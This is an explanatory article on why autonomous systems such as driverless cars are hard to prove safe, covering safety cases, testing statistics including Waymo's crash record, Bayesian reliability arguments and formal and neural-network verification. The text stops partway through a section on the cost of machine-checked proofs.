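# Assessing complex autonomous systems: the limits of whole-system assessment and safety arguments built from component assertions

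## What does a safety argument for an autonomous system consist of?

An autonomous system is given a goal, then chooses and carries out actions to achieve it without continuous human direction. Examples include driverless cars, drones and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes autonomy from automation partly by the environment. An assembly-line robot may run without human intervention, but its environment is controlled so strictly that engineers can predict everything the robot will do. By contrast, a driverless car on a public road meets situations that its designers did not anticipate.

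Before an autonomous system goes into service, someone usually has to show that it is safe enough. They typically do this with a safety argument, also called a safety case or assurance case, which links evidence through intermediate claims to the conclusion that the system is safe enough. Safety engineers began to ask for explicit safety arguments in the 1970s, and certification in civil aviation, defence and infrastructure now relies on them. Many people think autonomous systems are becoming too complex for anyone to argue about the whole system at once, and the main response is to build the argument from claims about the parts.

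### Reliability, correctness and safety

A system is correct if it meets its specification, the statement of what it should do, so a single wrong output makes it incorrect. Reliability is a matter of degree. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) defines it as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A braking program with a bug that shows up once in a billion kilometres is incorrect but highly reliable. Reliability depends on the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs and situations that the system meets in use. The same program would be less reliable in a country where the situation that triggers the bug is common, even with no change to its code.

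Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, where an accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss, including lost equipment and lost missions as well as injuries. A system can meet its specification and still be unsafe. The accepted explanation for the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an uncrewed NASA spacecraft, is that its landing legs gave off spurious electrical signals as they unfolded during the descent, and the software responded by shutting off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Engineers expected these signals, which were not a malfunction, but the software team had been instructed that such signals meant touchdown, so the software was following its specification.

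A train that halts whenever its equipment develops a fault is the opposite case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, treat this as a safe failure, in which the operator takes the train out of service and the passengers arrive late. A train that did this every week would be very unreliable but still safe. However, Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that a protective shutdown can itself be dangerous in the wrong situation, and a car that brakes hard for no reason on a motorway may well get hit from behind.

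### A car with automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a car gets dangerously close to the vehicle ahead. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified version to demonstrate a software tool for building safety arguments.

Their car has three sensors that estimate the distance to the vehicle in front. The radar's manufacturer guarantees a bound on its error, provided that the vehicle in front has at least a certain width. The laser's manufacturer gives a similar guarantee, provided that there is no rain or snow in the air. The camera has no guarantee and is the only learned component in the car, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from explicitly written rules. A fusion step takes the three readings and passes their median to the controller, which adjusts the throttle to keep a set distance in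 ordinary driving. A small safety filter overrides this with full braking when the estimated distance falls below a danger threshold that depends on speed. The final component is the brakes.

All of this runs in simulation, where each sensor reading is the true distance plus an artificial error. For the camera, that error is a little random noise, so the example has a place for a learned component but no trained network. It shows well how the pieces of a safety argument fit together, but it is poor evidence of how real cameras fail.

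*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of an error. Suppose a narrow vehicle is 30 metres ahead of the car. The radar misses it and reports 60 metres, while the laser reports 30 and the camera 31. The radar has failed, and for the car as a whole that failure is a fault and the 60-metre reading is an error. The car uses the median, 31 metres, and brakes in time, so the error does not cause the car to fail. Engineers call this fault tolerance.

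If snow also makes the laser report 5 metres, the median of 5, 31 and 60 is still 31, but the result now depends entirely on the camera, the only sensor with no guarantee.

Writers disagree about what counts as a failure. For Leveson, a component that meets its stated requirements has not failed, even if the requirements were bad. For Avizienis and colleagues, a component can also fail because its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The Mars lander's software failed by their definition but not by hers. Either way, checking the software against its specification would not have saved the spacecraft.

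A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. For the braking car, the obvious hazard is a gap to the vehicle ahead that is shorter than the car's stopping distance. How often this happens and whether the sensors can detect it depend on the operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and users the designers intend the car for.

### Claims, argument steps and evidence

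The top level of a safety argument is the system claim, a statement about the whole system that the rest of the argument has to support. In the braking example, regulators dictate the form of this claim: the car must stay at least *x* metres behind the car in front in at least *y* per cent of cases, with confidence *z*. The confidence is how strongly the evidence supports the percentage, which describes the car itself, so more testing can raise *z* without any change to the car.

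Under the system claim come component assertions, each of them a claim that one component behaves in a stated way under stated assumptions. A small argument for the car needs three, if the sensors and the fusion step count as a single component:

| Component | Assertion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and fusion | The estimated distance is within a stated error of the true distance | Where both manufacturers' conditions hold, their guarantees and a proof about the median; elsewhere, simulated driving |
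| Controller | Whenever the estimated distance is below the danger threshold for the current speed, the output is full braking | A proof that a computer has checked |
| Brakes | Full braking reduces speed by at least a stated amount | Separate braking tests |

Different rows use different kinds of evidence, and some of it is only a placeholder. For example, Vin and colleagues assumed, without running any braking tests, that the brakes perform as stated with a probability of at least 99%, at 99.9% confidence, reasoning that a manufacturer could measure this.

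A safety argument consists of claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) treat claims as true-or-false statements about the system and its surroundings, and evidence as a record of an observation or experiment. An argument step is the reasoning that leads from evidence to a claim, or from several claims to a larger one.

For the car, the top step is roughly that a nearly correct distance estimate leads the controller to order full braking soon enough, which slows the car and keeps it clear of the car ahead. Whether braking starts soon enough has to be calculated. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle, and its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is 400/16,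 or 25 metres. Adding 2 metres for the gap that must remain, 2 metres for a tenth of a second's delay and 1 metre for sensor error gives a danger threshold of at least 30 metres at that speed. If the sensor error could reach 5 metres, a 30-metre threshold would be too short. All three assertions could still be true as written, but the system claim would not follow from them.

Bloomfield and Rushby want such steps to be deductive, which means that the truth of the smaller claims guarantees the truth of the larger one. This often requires an extra claim, which they call a side condition, that the list of smaller claims is complete. The list in the table above is incomplete. The danger threshold depends on speed, so a speedometer that reads low would make the threshold too short, and no row covers the speedometer. Vin and colleagues do include a claim that the speed reading is accurate, but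 they assume it without arguing for it.

The steps from evidence to claims also need care because, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, evidence has weight only if it discriminates between a claim and its negation. Braking tests on dry asphalt are reasonable evidence about dry roads, but they may come out well whether or not the brakes would meet the assertion in the wet, so they provide almost no evidence about wet roads.

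Assumptions connect the parts of a safety argument. Adler and Klaes describe how a manufacturer can assemble an argument from those of its suppliers. Each supplier's claim holds under certain assumptions, and the arguments for other components have to show that those assumptions hold. Engineers call such a pair of assumption and guarantee a contract. Some assumptions can't be guaranteed by any component. In their example, an infrared camera can find a worker only if body heat shows through the clothing, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what workers wear. Likewise, the laser needs clear air, and no part of the car can stop the snow. The carmaker must either exclude snow from the operating domain or find other evidence that the car is safe on snowy roads. Vin and colleagues do the latter by testing those conditions in simulation.

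Programmers use the word "assertion" more narrowly, for a condition written into the code that the program evaluates when it reaches that line. If the condition is false, the program normally halts. For example, `assert distance >= 0` in the fusion step would catch a negative distance, but it could not check whether a reading of 31 metres was accurate, because the program has no access to the true distance. An `assert` statement also checks only the current run, and programmers often switch such checks off in the version they release. A component assertion covers every situation that its assumptions allow, including those that have not happened yet, but it cannot support a safety argument until someone supplies evidence for it.

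Both uses go back to a talk at Cambridge in 1949, in which Alan Turing proposed that a programmer should state definite assertions that others could check one at a time, and from which the correctness of the whole program would follow. He compared this to writing down the total of each column in a long sum, so that a checker doesn't have to do the whole addition at once.

### The complexity argument and the proposed response

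The case against assessing an autonomous system as a whole rests on four premises:

1. Testing cannot reach the failure rates that safety requires.
2. Exhaustive analysis of the whole system is out of reach.
3. Learned components have no full specification and resist understanding.
4. Interactions among components produce failures that no component shows alone.

From these it is supposed to follow that nobody can establish the reliability and correctness of the system as a whole.

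Bloomfield and Rushby begin their discussion of testing with commercial aircraft, where catastrophic failures must occur no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. To support that rate by observation alone, engineers would have to run the system for about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years, without a failure.

Exhaustive analysis would avoid the wait by covering every possible case on paper. Vin and colleagues list three obstacles: some components' internal workings can't be reasoned about formally, real environments are too varied to model in a form that proof methods can use, and a small change, such as retraining one component, can invalidate all the previous analysis.

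The premise about learned components concerns both how they are specified and how well developers understand them. Leahy and colleagues observe that people expect a human decision-maker to act reasonably, but that it is very hard to write down what counts as reasonable as requirements for a machine. Engineers can get past the limits of testing aircraft software because they know its design well enough to argue that it contains few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this argument infeasible for learned components, because developers arrive at the components' behaviour by experiment on a limited set of examples and the inner workings remain opaque.

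Interactions between components destroyed the Mars lander. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, illustrate the general point with a valve in an industrial plant. An engineer can assess the valve's reliability by examining it, but whether the plant is acceptably safe depends on how the valve's behaviour relates to the other components and often to conditions outside the plant. The same valve may be safe in one plant and dangerous in another.

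Under the proposed approach, engineers make a precise assertion about each component, state the assumptions behind it, and support it with whatever evidence suits that component. They then derive the claim about the whole system from these assertions and the way the components connect, a step called composition.

Recent work treats the task of building safety arguments from component evidence as unfinished. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that the reliability of these systems must be understood in compositional terms because they often consist of separate interacting parts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says the central scientific problem is combining component evidence into defensible claims about the system, because no single form of evidence, whether from verification or from monitoring in operation, automatically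 implies that the complete system is safe.

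## Why can testing alone not show that the system is safe?

The most direct way to find out whether a driverless car is safe is to drive it and count the crashes. This takes a long time because serious crashes are rare even among human drivers. A short calculation gives the minimum time needed.

### The failure-free test

Suppose a car fails at an average rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − *r*, so the chance over *n* miles is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for small *r* is almost exactly exp(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below *r*, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a car with rate *r* would complete it only 5% of the time. Setting exp(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, which is about 3, so the test has to cover about 3/*r* miles.

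The 95% means that a car with a rate of *r* or higher would have had at most a one-in-twenty chance of such a clean run. It is not the probability that the car's rate is below *r*, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

A modest reliability target takes little testing to support. In the braking example, 688 test stops in a row without a failure would support the manufacturer's claim, at 99.9% confidence, that the brakes perform as stated at least 99% of the time. Deaths on the road are much rarer, so testing for them takes far more driving. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5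 years to do this. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Showing a modest improvement over human drivers takes far more. Suppose the driverless cars' true fatality rate is 20% lower. Over 11 billion miles, one would expect about 124 deaths with human drivers and about 99 with the driverless cars, and much smaller counts could easily differ by that proportion through luck. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving several such claims would need:

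| Claim about the fatality rate | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, if nobody dies during the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | about 500 years |
| Lower than the human rate, if it is truly 5% lower | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 years |

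The last two rows assume 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. A developer willing to accept a 50% chance of detection could test for the 20% improvement with 5 billion miles.

### What 271 million driverless miles have established

In 2016 no company had a fleet that could drive such distances. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, now reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, across five American urban areas. The fleet drove roughly 100 million of those miles in the last six months. At that rate, it takes about six weeks to cover the distance the hundred imaginary cars would cover in a year.

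The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. It reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, 95% fewer than the human benchmark of 0.21. Its cars were in about 3 such crashes, while human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance.

That gap is far too large to be luck. If Waymo's true rate equalled the benchmark, the chance of 3 or fewer crashes would be less than one in a billion billion. With 95% confidence, the true rate is at least 86% below the benchmark. Waymo's mileage is enough to show this because serious-injury crashes are fairly common. At 0.21 crashes per million miles, the 3/*r* rule requires only 14 million miles without a failure, and Waymo has driven 19 times that distance.

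Fatal crashes are too rare to analyze in the same way. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reported two in Waymo's first 127 million miles, neither of which the company was directly responsible for. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of cars that included an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a Waymo was slowing to enter a car park when a motorcycle ran into it from behind. The rider came off and landed in front of another car, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). The Waymo was traveling at 8 miles per hour, according to the company's federal crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

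Waymo doesn't publish a separate fatality rate, but every fatal crash also belongs in its serious-injury category. That category has a total of about 3 crashes, so there could have been at most one more fatal crash by June 2026, unless Waymo was still waiting for a police report. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car struck a man in Dallas in August 2026, and that he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. That crash happened too late to be in the data.

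If the total through June is two, Waymo's record is consistent with a fleet no safer than human drivers, and also with a much safer one. A fleet exactly as deadly as the average American driver would average about 3 deaths in 271.3 million miles, and would have a 43% chance of two or fewer. The 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles, more than double the human rate of 1.09. To bring that limit down to the human rate, the company would need about 578 million miles in total, with no further fatal crash.

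The comparison is rough in other ways too. The national figure counts deaths, whereas Waymo counts how many of its own vehicles were in crashes. A human benchmark that counted vehicles would be higher, because many fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle. The national figure also includes motorways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little.

With so few fatal crashes, the average rate can change a lot. Two fatal crashes in 127 million miles is one per 64 million, which is worse than the US average of roughly one death per 80 million miles, as a Berkeley researcher pointed out to Zipper. If the count was still two in June 2026, the rate had fallen to one per 136 million miles, which is better than the US average. Neither rate deserves much weight. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, expects a clear comparison at around 2 billion miles,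 and Waymo's director of safety research agrees that the mileage is still too low for conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

### How far to trust the comparison

The human benchmark is an estimate that varies widely by location. Waymo puts the human rate of serious-injury crashes at 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) matched vehicle types, road types and locations in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for the time of day because the records of human mileage are annual averages.

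Some of the remaining differences favour Waymo. Around half of its California mileage is driven without passengers, so there are fewer people on board to injure. Koopman told Zipper that he would therefore expect robotaxis to do only a third as much harm to occupants as regular taxis. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Underreporting works against Waymo, because many human crashes never reach the police and Waymo does not correct for this in the serious-injury benchmark.

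But the benchmark would have to be about seven times too high to overturn the serious-injury result. Empty seats can't account for that, especially as Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. An outside study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), used federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, and 81% below for crashes with injuries, over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's own figure for injuries is 82%.

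A system can have a good average safety record and still have a particular weakness. Waymo's injury record improves least on human drivers in rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. Understanding AI reviewed 78 of Waymo's more serious crashes and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them. Most of those looked like the other driver's fault, but in a couple the Waymo may have braked for something that wasn't there. An engineer working on automatic emergency braking would want to find those cases, and the overall crash rate doesn't identify them.

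The calculation also treats all the miles as tests of one unchanging system, but Waymo has changed its software repeatedly. It pools the releases because splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every update may invalidate the earlier experience, and he has suggested that companies "reset the odometer" after major ones. At Waymo's recent pace of about 17 million miles a month, a new release running on the whole fleet would need most of a month without a serious-injury crash to show with 95% confidence that it matches the human benchmark. To show the same for deaths, it would need well over a year without a fatal crash.

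Resetting the mileage count to zero is probably too strict for an update that leaves most of the software unchanged. But anyone who wants to count the miles driven before the update has to show, by analysing the design, that the change could not have affected the behaviour in question, because more miles on the old software can't show that.

New places raise a similar problem because they change the operational profile. By March 2026 Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, and Waymo (2026) estimated that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious-injury crashes over that distance. A fleet only as safe as that driver would have had a 30% chance of having no such crashes. Different kinds of road can also bring out new behaviour. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop using freeways after some of its cars drove through a construction zone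 and another tried to overtake a police car that was controlling traffic.

Finally, all this evidence came after the cars were in service. Waymo calls it retrospective validation and says it uses other means, including a safety case, to decide whether a release is ready. The crash record is good evidence that those earlier decisions turned out well, but it could not have supported the first one because it did not exist yet.

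### One failure in a billion hours

At 25 miles per hour, one road death every 92 million miles is one every 3.7 million hours or so. The aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is about 270 times stricter. A billion hours without a failure would give only 63% confidence that an aircraft system meets that target. Reaching 95% confidence would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running ten thousand copies at once would cut that to about 34 years.

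Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined ways to reduce the testing needed to demonstrate a very low failure rate. One is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs and extrapolate from that trend. They found that this still takes too much testing when the target rate is so low. Another is to run several separately written programs side by side, so that one can fail without bringing down the system. Multiplying the programs' failure probabilities gives the probability that they all fail only if the failures are independent, and testing that assumption at such low rates is as infeasible as testing the original system.

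Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit using Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it on the evidence. If an assessor with no prior knowledge treats every failure rate as equally plausible and then sees *t* hours without a failure, the chance that the system survives a further *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another thousand, and about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion. An assessor who is confident that it will last the billion hours must be basing nearly all of that confidence on something other than the test.

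### What prior evidence can add

Neither paper rules out evidence from outside the tests. Engineers usually know a good deal about a system before they test it, and if their analysis of the design gives good reason to think it contains no dangerous faults, failure-free testing has much less left to establish. But it is hard to put numbers on that reason, because ordinary Bayesian inference needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can honestly supply those.

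Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed in a 2011 paper, needs much less. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as being 90% sure that the system has no fault that could cause a catastrophic failure. The method then spreads the other 10% over possible failure rates in the least favourable way and reports the result. A very high rate would have shown up in the test, and a very low one would rarely cause a failure, so the worst case lies in between. If the forecast period is ten times as long as the test, the worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in four test periods.

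With a 90% starting belief, the worst case compares with ignorance as follows:

| Next period of operation | Chance of no failure, starting from ignorance | Chance of no failure, starting 90% sure of no fault |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the test | 50% | at least 97% |
| 10 times as long | 9% | at least 93% |
| 100 times as long | 1% | at least 90% |

The last column never falls below 90%, however long the system runs, because the assessor starts out 90% sure that the system has no such fault, and a system without the fault never fails in that way. But the result depends heavily on that starting belief. If the assessor is only 50% sure, the guarantee for a period ten times as long as the test drops from 93% to 60%. A single catastrophic failure would also show that the system does have such a fault.

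The table also suggests a way to begin service before testing has reached the final target, which Bloomfield and Rushby discuss as bootstrapping. Suppose an aircraft system has completed 1,000 hours of testing without a failure. The operator then puts a few aircraft into service for the next 10,000 hours. If those hours also pass without a failure, they become the evidence for the next 100,000, flown with a larger fleet. Six such tenfold steps lead from 1,000 hours to a billion. Waymo has expanded in a similar way, with public service starting in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

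For cars, the starting belief has to be weaker, because other drivers can run into a driverless car and nobody can claim that it will never be in a fatal crash. An assessor might instead start out 90% sure that the fatality rate is no more than half the human rate. On the least favourable assumptions, 137 million miles without a death would then be enough to make the assessor 95% sure that the rate is no higher than the human rate. That is about half the distance that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires, but still far more than a company can drive before launch.

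The method depends on having a sound basis for the 90%. For aircraft software, that basis is detailed knowledge of the design. Developers of learned components don't have this knowledge, and without it the method adds little to the test results. Doubt about the design argument itself can lower the starting figure further.

Koopman objects to stepwise deployment because early users bear more of the risk. In the aircraft example, after 1,000 hours without a failure, the worst-case chance of a failure in the next 1,000 is 2.6%. After 100,000 hours without a failure, the same 2.6% applies to the next 100,000, so the worst-case risk per hour is a hundred times lower. With driverless cars, pedestrians and other drivers also face the early risk, though they never chose to take part. A company can limit the harm by starting at low speeds, on easy roads or with safety drivers, but its safety record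 is then mostly evidence about those conditions.

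## Why not prove the whole system correct?

A proof would be useful when failures are too rare to observe, because it can cover every situation, not just those that come up on a test drive. But Sifakis and Harel (2022) argue in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* that whole autonomous systems cannot be proved correct because they are too complex for the traditional techniques, in which engineers reason about a model of the design. They think only simulation and testing can realistically validate the complete system.

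### What a proof covers

Suppose the braking car is approaching a stationary vehicle at speed *v*, with a gap *d* between them. This calculation leaves out sensor error and delay for now. Full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, so its stopping distance is *v*²/16. During full braking, the gap shrinks at rate *v*. The stopping distance shrinks at the same rate, because its rate of change is 2*v* × (−8)/16 = −*v*. The difference, *d* − *v*²/16, therefore stays constant until the car stops. If the car starts braking at 20 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres, the difference is 30 − 20²/16 = 5 metres, which is how far from the vehicle it will stop.

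The same few lines cover every starting speed, every gap and every instant in between. Engineers call this constant difference an invariant, meaning a property that stays true throughout.

The proof relies on a model of the system, in which the brakes deliver their full force at once, and a specification, which is that the car must not touch the vehicle ahead. It also relies on a model of the environment, in which the other vehicle stays still and the road has enough grip. If a wet road limits deceleration to 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop and hits the other vehicle at 10 metres per second. The proof is still valid, but it assumes more grip than the wet road provides.

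### Searching every state

Few systems can be proved correct with a line of calculus, so engineers often use model checking, in which a computer searches the possible states of a model of the system. The checker begins with the possible starting states, works out every state that can come next, adds any it has not seen before, and repeats. If it reaches a collision, it prints the steps that led there. If it runs out of new states without finding a collision, then no collision is possible in the model.

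A crude model of the braking car might record the gap in whole metres from 0 to 100, the speed in whole metres per second from 0 to 30, and whether the brakes are on. That makes 101 × 31 × 2, or 6,262 states, which a computer can search instantly. Two such cars have about 39 million joint states, and three have about 245 billion.

This growth is called state explosion. In general, *n* on-off variables give 2ⁿ states:

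| On-off variables | States | Time at a billion states per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

An ordinary number in a computer's memory can take up 64 on-off variables, so even a small program can make this kind of search infeasible.

But a checker can examine many states at once. In 1990 Burch, Clarke and colleagues checked a circuit design with more than 10²⁰ states using formulas that each represented a huge set of states. Engineers can also merge states whose differences do not matter. For some questions about the braking car, they need to know only whether the gap is longer than the stopping distance. A large state count is therefore weak evidence that a system cannot be proved correct. Much depends on whether the design is regular enough for such shortcuts.

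### What the impossibility theorems imply

Some arguments against whole-system proof are based on mathematics rather than the size of the search. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Suppose a tool could always tell whether a braking program will ever release the brakes at the wrong moment. We could then take any other program and write a new one that runs it and then releases the brakes at the wrong moment. The new program misbehaves exactly when the one inside it finishes, so the tool could tell whether any given program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that, so the tool can't exist.

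It follows that every automatic verifier must give up, run forever or answer wrongly on some programs. Verifiers for ordinary programming languages return "unknown" when they cannot decide. They are still useful enough to have an annual competition, and *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) covers its fifteenth round. Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem does not apply to a car's computer, because its memory is finite and an exhaustive search would eventually settle any question about it. The practical obstacle to such a search is state explosion.

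A car is also a hybrid system, meaning it combines continuous motion with a controller that switches between modes. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues showed in 1995 that, even for quite simple classes of hybrid system, no algorithm can decide whether a system can ever reach a given state, such as a collision. A continuous quantity can hold a number with unlimited precision, so a hybrid system can simulate a computer with unlimited memory, and Turing's result applies again. One invariant was still enough to prove the braking car safe under the stated assumptions, though it is a hybrid system. General algorithms exist for more restricted classes, including systems whose only continuous quantities are clocks that all run at the same rate.

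For many neural networks, a proof of correctness could take too long to compute. These networks are often built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is either on or off, so a network of 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns to consider. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but every known method of finding one or showing that none exists takes exponentially long in the worst case.

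Test problems from an annual contest for verifiers help explain this result. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 100 networks that encode logic puzzles. Each puzzle asks whether some setting of true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions. Half of each network evaluates the conditions, and the other half rejects any input that is not exactly 0 or 1. The network can produce the forbidden output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every puzzle of this kind, and nobody knows how to build such a verifier.

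The puzzles have up to 100 variables, and so up to 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, but four of the tools solved all 100 networks with a limit of about 100 seconds each. The theorem concerns the hardest cases, and random puzzles of this size are not very hard for modern methods.

These theorems concern methods that would have to work on every system of a certain kind, so they don't show that any particular system cannot be verified. An engineer needs only one design that does the job and can be verified. Programmers of safety-critical software already avoid constructs that are hard to analyse, such as loops with no fixed limit. In the braking example, the rule that orders full braking is small enough for a computer-checked proof, however complicated the rest of the car is.

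Designing a network to be easier to verify can make it less accurate, however. Ladner and colleagues include image classifiers trained for easier verification. One of them correctly labels 83.5% of test images from a standard ten-category set, while ordinary networks label well over 95% correctly. For 66% of the images, a verifier proved that the label is right and stays right when every pixel value changes by up to 2/255 of its range. When the permitted change is four times as large, a comparable network labels 57% correctly, and the verifier can prove only 35%. A carmaker would be reluctant to accept a camera network that misses more pedestrians in exchange for behaviour that is easier to prove.

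### What neural-network verifiers can handle

Most leading verifiers pass ranges of values through a network. If an input lies between 2 and 5, a ReLU unit that subtracts 10 from it is always off, so the verifier doesn't have to consider the case where it is on. For units that could be on or off, the verifier splits the problem in two and calculates tighter ranges for each half. It continues until it has proved the property, found a counterexample or run out of time.

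This has made it much faster to verify the networks on which Katz and colleagues first tried their method. These networks belong to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions about the same networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

The 2026 results for vision are more mixed:

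| Network | Size | Property | Result of the winning tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (45 networks) | 13,000 parameters each | The turn advice meets a stated rule across a range of flight situations | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Two small vision transformers | About 70,000 parameters each | The label survives tiny pixel changes | 123 of 200 proved |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | The label survives small pixel changes | None of 45 proved, 36 refuted |
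| Cut-down YOLO object detector | 52 × 52-pixel images | At least one box still finds the object after small pixel changes | 66 of 72 proved |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | The label survives small changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 proved |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network has a perfect score, while the much smaller traffic-sign classifiers have no proofs. Most of the traffic-sign properties could not be proved because they were false, and for each of these the tool found a slightly altered image that the network misclassified. Finding these errors is useful because the network is meant for cars.

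The proofs also differ in how much they cover. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, and each is a physical quantity such as a distance or an angle, so an engineer can state a rule for a whole range of encounters. Each of the 18 VGG16 proofs covers only slight variations on one photograph, so even together they provide no guarantee about other photographs.

Verifying perception in a real car is much further out of reach. One colour frame from a 1920 × 1080 camera contains 6.2 million values, about 770 times as many as the cut-down YOLO detector receives. That detector already replaces most of YOLOv2, which is about ten years old, with a much smaller network. Carmakers rarely publish the sizes of their networks, but Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, an open model that turns camera video into driving decisions, has about 10 billion parameters, some 70 times as many as VGG16. The largest networks in the contest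 are not growing quickly either. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same 138-million-parameter network as its largest.

Even if verifiers could handle networks of that size, someone would still have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* therefore recommends focusing proofs on the components and properties for which people can specify correctness.

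A verifier's answer also depends on how it models the computer's arithmetic. Many verifiers treat that arithmetic as exact, but real networks round at every step. The 2026 contest included 50 new questions about adaptive cruise control, the subject closest to the braking car. The winning tool answered all of them, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one question received both a proof and a counterexample. The organisers penalised none of the three tools, which under their rules implies that the disputed counterexample held only within a rounding tolerance of 0.0001. An engineer can allow for rounding by requiring a margin larger than the error it causes, provided that someone has worked out how large that error can be.

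Verifiers can also have bugs. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, while the winner reported 123. The designers had removed most of the questions for which they could find counterexamples, so the results could not establish whether ACT was better than the winner or had reported incorrect proofs. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

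### What AI-written proofs make cheaper

For a long time, proving a large system correct took too much labour to attempt. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and decides what runs. In 2009, researchers finished a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code met their specification. The work took about 20 person-years, including developing the tools and methods, or about two lines of code per person per working day. At that rate, a million lines would take 2,300 person-years. The proof of CompCert, a compiler for the C language, was another landmark, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that it took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof.

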